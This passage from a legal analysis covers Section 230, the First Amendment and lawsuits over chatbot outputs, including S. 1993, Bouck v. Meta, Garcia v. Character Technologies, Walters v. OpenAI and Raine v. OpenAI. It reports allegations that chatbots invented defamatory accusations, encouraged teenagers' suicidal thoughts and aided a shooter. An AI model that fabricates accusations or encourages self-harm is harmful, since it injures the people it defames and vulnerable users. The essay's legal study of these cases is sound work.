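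Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks Section 230 already excludes chatbots but still wants a bill. In his March 2026 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he warned that a mistaken lower-court precedent would take "yet another generation to correct". In *Learning From Section 230*, the Institute for Family Studies' republication of the testimony, he attributed the original law's problems to poor foresight and a failure to let the law evolve with the technology. He did not want Congress to give broad, practically unchangeable immunity to an industry that lawmakers do not yet understand.

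Carson makes a good argument for legislating early, because companies build their businesses around an immunity and then defend it, but his argument doesn't justify S. 1993's wording. A bill could provide that a service is the information content provider of whatever its model originates, which would prevent the precedent he fears without affecting quotations or moderation. Judges would still have to decide whether a model "originates" a summary of somebody else's article, which is also the most difficult question under the existing statute.

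### The vote that never happened

In December 2023 Hawley tried to pass the bill without a debate or a recorded vote. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* describes rumours of several attempts to "hotline" it, which means asking senators' offices privately whether anyone objects. On December 11, a coalition opposed the bill in a letter to the Senate's party leaders, published by R Street Institute (2023). The coalition warned of threats to free expression, content moderation and innovation, and denied that the bill was "targeting any clear problem". The signatories listed in TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation to Americans for Prosperity.

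Senator Josh Hawley went to the Senate floor on December 13 and asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. His office, in *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), quoted him as saying that the bill would make "huge companies" liable "like any other company" and let parents go to court on the "same terms as anybody else". The bill has no size threshold, so it would also have applied to small companies. Hawley also complained that technology companies censor people they dislike, but the bill kept the clause that most directly protects companies when they remove posts.

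Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, which ended the attempt. Techdirt, which had campaigned against the bill, was surprised that the objection came from him. The Senate never voted on the merits. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the referral to committee on the day of introduction as the last formal action, and BillTrack50's *US S1993* records the bill as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended.

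### Later bills

National Review's *A Misguided Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which opposed S. 1993, predicted that the idea would return. It did in the autumn of 2025, when Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill for AI systems. This is presumably the Hawley–Durbin legislation that Carson urged Congress to pass, which he said would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. It goes further than S. 1993, which only removed a defence. Reason (2025) pointed out that the new bill's definition of harm includes "mental or psychological anguish" and emotional distress. Lyons's 2021 complaint about "severe emotional injury" seems to apply with more force here, since the newer definition does not require the distress to be severe. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a separate AI risk evaluation bill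 in the same week.

Another Senate proposal, a long AI bill, would go further. One of its titles would repeal Section 230 altogether two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Repeal would make it irrelevant whether a chatbot is an information content provider, but only by removing immunity from every website that hosts other people's posts. Lyons's testimony is strongest against this option, because he argued that established companies can absorb the cost of moderation and lawsuits more easily than the start-ups that might displace them.

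Congress had not passed the Hawley–Durbin bill when Carson testified in March 2026. Searches did not establish the status of either the bill or the repeal proposal as of late 2026.

The White House has meanwhile moved towards protecting developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* describes a 2026 framework that calls for a single national standard for AI and recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". If Congress adopted this recommendation, it could protect OpenAI from a state lawsuit over a libel that a user had deliberately prompted its chatbot to produce. It would be much less help to a company whose chatbot invented a fraud conviction when a user asked who someone was.

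## Lawsuits over chatbot outputs and Lyons's First Amendment argument

A company without Section 230 immunity can still argue that the plaintiff has no valid claim, or that the First Amendment limits or bars the claim. *Bouck v. Meta*, a 2026 case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, shows how little plaintiffs can gain by defeating a Section 230 defence. The plaintiffs said the ads had drawn them into buying a Chinese penny stock while the scam's organisers sold their own shares. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which uses generative AI to improve advertisers' copy, had written some of the false statements.

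Eric Goldman, a law professor who blogs about internet law, covers the case in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In March, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration", but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta". The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he held that Section 230 protected Meta from claims by victims of a similar scam, who complained only that its algorithms had spread ads the scammers wrote.

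Goldman suggests that, after *Bouck*, Section 230 may cover text that a model copies but not text that it creates. That reading may be too broad, because the plaintiffs alleged that the tool had added false statements. The ruling therefore weakens the Section 230 defense of a company whose chatbot embellishes a user's accusation against Jane Roe, but it is less relevant to a faithful summary. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter also point out that Seeborg took the allegations as true and made no findings of fact.

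The plaintiffs overcame Section 230 in March by arguing that Meta had helped create the ads, but they lost the case in June because of that argument. Seeborg agreed with Meta that if it had helped create the ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements to people buying securities, and a federal statute bars state-law suits of that kind.

### How the two protections differ

Congress can narrow or repeal Section 230, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have done for generative AI, but it cannot remove a First Amendment defence by statute. Section 230 gives more complete protection where it applies, because a court generally need not consider how false or harmful the information was if someone else supplied it.

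The First Amendment defence often makes a claim harder to prove without defeating it, and how much it protects depends on the kind of speech. A public figure suing for libel must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was, while a private person such as Roe can usually recover by proving negligence. The First Amendment does not protect incitement or obscenity.

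In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened another advantage of Section 230, early dismissal. In *California v. Meta*, the court held that the statute provides a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) explains that a company that loses on Section 230 in the trial court therefore cannot appeal at once. Techdirt complained that the judges had removed "the part that actually mattered". That is somewhat exaggerated, since a trial judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start, but a company may now face much more litigation before it can get a judge's mistake corrected.

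### Lyons's argument, step by step

In a March 18, 2026 article, Lyons argues that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. He first notes that the threshold for First Amendment protection is low. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court protected violent video games because they communicate ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech because people can read and assess the information in it. Courts have also protected recipes and instruction manuals.

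He then discusses the *Spence* test, which courts use to decide whether conduct such as burning a flag counts as expression. In his summary, the conduct must convey a particular message that people are likely to understand. Lyons thinks it would be strange to protect wordless conduct under this test but not words that answer a user's question.

Flag burning is an imperfect comparison for Lyons's argument because a person who burns a flag intends to say something, and it is not obvious that anyone intends a particular chatbot answer. His examples of ordinary written information support him better, since a recipe is useful to a cook whatever the person who wrote it had in mind.

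Lyons argues that the First Amendment can protect expression without a human speaker, as long as the expression is "communicative in character". He points out that it already protects corporate, anonymous and fictional speech, and that *Brown* covered scenes that arise when a player interacts with computer-controlled characters. But people write anonymous pamphlets and design video games, even when readers and players don't know who they are. His examples therefore don't quite show that speech can be protected without a human author, only that a court need not identify that author.

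His argument about listeners fills this gap better. In *Virginia Pharmacy*, the Supreme Court protected advertising of prescription drug prices partly because the public had an interest in knowing them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, it protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. Lyons applies the same reasoning to a patient who asks about a diagnosis or a tenant who asks about her legal rights. If the government blocks the answer, the user loses information she wanted, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

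Lyons concedes that governments can still regulate chatbot outputs. He asks courts and legislators to use existing First Amendment rules and to weigh enforcement against the speech it might discourage. This modest conclusion leaves open which rule should apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager.

### Whether a company can use both defences

An ordinary website can invoke both Section 230 and the First Amendment without contradiction, even though the first defense says that somebody else supplied the information and the second may seem to claim the same words as the website's own. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a private party's compilation of other people's speech can itself be expressive, so a website can defend its selection of posts as its own expression without having written any of them.

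A chatbot company has to be more careful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of both creators and users. If OpenAI defended a false sentence about Roe by citing its own expressive choices, her lawyer could quote that defense as evidence that OpenAI was responsible "in part" for creating the sentence.

Lyons's argument largely avoids this problem because a company can say that users have a right to receive the answer without saying who wrote it. His AEI colleague Clay Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, had already pointed out that the right to receive speech lets a court avoid deciding whether a chatbot or its creators are speaking. Lyons's argument allows a company to use both defences, but it does not strengthen the Section 230 defence, because Lyons does not identify "another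 information content provider", as the statute requires.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was the first to face the speech question, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional and celebrity characters. Garcia alleged that he had become dependent on the app and fallen in love with a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among other claims.

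The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that Character.AI was not a product. They did not rely on Section 230. A commentator quoted by Fortune saw this as "kind of a recognition" that the Section 230 defence probably would not work for chatbots. That is plausible, but a company can also leave out an argument for tactical reasons, and a Section 230 argument about whose words these were fits awkwardly with the claim that users have a right to the conversations.

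In May 2025 Conway accepted part of the First Amendment argument. She held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, much as a beer vendor had challenged an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But users have a First Amendment right to receive the output only if it is speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it was. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were similar. She did not think "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech merely because they were words.

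Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had wondered whether a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts has made an expressive choice of its own, or whether the model has decided what to remove. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that example. Conway's reasoning is a problem for Lyons because it leads back to the search for a human being, which he calls unnecessary. Lyons does not discuss Barrett's opinion, but he could reasonably reply that she was asking whether deleting a post expresses anything, whereas a chatbot's answer consists of words that a reader can understand.

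Conway did not decide whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech, although Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing Garcia, summarised the ruling as a finding that they "are not protected speech". She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the other claims against Character Technologies proceed. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the company's request for permission to appeal immediately, which a free speech group supported. The case then settled, so no appeals court resolved the speech question.

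### Defamation suits against OpenAI and Google

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT falsely said he had been sued for embezzlement, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the firm that defended OpenAI. ChatGPT's claim resembles the invented accusation against Jane Roe, the kind of case where a company's Section 230 argument is weakest. OpenAI still won under ordinary defamation law on May 19, 2025.

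According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact. It also found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, showed that the company had been neither negligent nor malicious. The law firm cites *Walters* as a chatbot case that was not decided on Section 230.

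The court's reasoning about warnings could give AI companies too much protection. If a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes prevents anyone from reasonably believing a specific accusation, a company could become nearly immune by posting one. Yet people rely on chatbots' answers, and companies promote chatbots partly as a way to find information. The finding about OpenAI's efforts is easier to defend because it concerns what the company did to prevent errors.

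A Delaware judge let a similar suit go forward in July 2026. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel AI questions for later. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. That is weak evidence, since his own suit alleges that the chatbot made things up about him. But Adams would not reject the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. Her decision is compatible with *Walters*, which ended at a later stage, after the court could consider what OpenAI had done.

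### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the later cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his life. According to Public Knowledge, their claims were nearly identical to Garcia's: defective design, failure to warn of known risks, negligence and deceptive trade practices. In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations".

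Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported in October that nobody had yet invoked Section 230 in the suits over harm to teenagers. This seems to have changed by April 2026, when Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that chatbot defendants had argued for Section 230 immunity.

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Section 230 or the First Amendment bars their claims.

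OpenAI also faces the speech question in a Florida federal court, where a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

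### The product liability reply

The plaintiffs in *Garcia* and *Raine* can answer Lyons by saying that they are suing over a badly designed product, which does not require them to prove that chatbot output isn't speech. This argument also helps them against Section 230, because a claim about a company's own design need not treat the company as the publisher of anybody's words. Quinn Emanuel, which defended *Garcia*, thinks AI developers may face more exposure from such claims than from those that would normally trigger Section 230.

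Conway adopted a version of this approach. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, so she held that Character.AI was a product only insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas expressed in it. She borrowed the distinction from a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone and the victim blamed the app for distracting the driver. The alleged defects in *Garcia* included failing to check users' ages, providing no way to report problems and using human mannerisms.

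The claim about age checks is the strongest, since a court could require the company to verify ages without deciding what any chatbot may say. The human mannerisms are harder to classify. Character.AI's chatbots stuttered and said "Uhm", which Garcia calls a design choice, but when a novelist gives a character a stutter, that is plainly part of the writing. If the real complaint is that the chatbot spoke lovingly to a vulnerable boy, calling this a design defect does not remove the First Amendment issue. Public Knowledge notes that judges have dismissed many suits over addictive social media designs on similar grounds, because the plaintiffs were really complaining about content.

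Eugene Volokh told Bloomberg Government that he does not think a jury should decide whether Shakespeare was unreasonable to portray teenage suicide romantically in *Romeo and Juliet*. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, rejects the comparison with human expression because a chatbot's output is "purely a process of statistical correlation". That description does not answer Lyons's point about listeners, who may value an answer however a machine produced it. A more practical difference is that Shakespeare wrote one text for everybody, while a chatbot responds to a particular user and can continue after that user has mentioned suicide. A company can try to detect such conversations and interrupt them.

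Lyons's examples of listeners, a patient and a tenant, also favour his argument because both are looking for information. The argument is weaker when the listener is a 14-year-old in a sexualised role-play, but stronger against a remedy that would make chatbots less useful to everyone. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18 in November 2025. A court order requiring every chatbot company to do the same would protect some children but prevent others from asking harmless questions, so the judge would have to consider users' right to receive information even in a product liability case.
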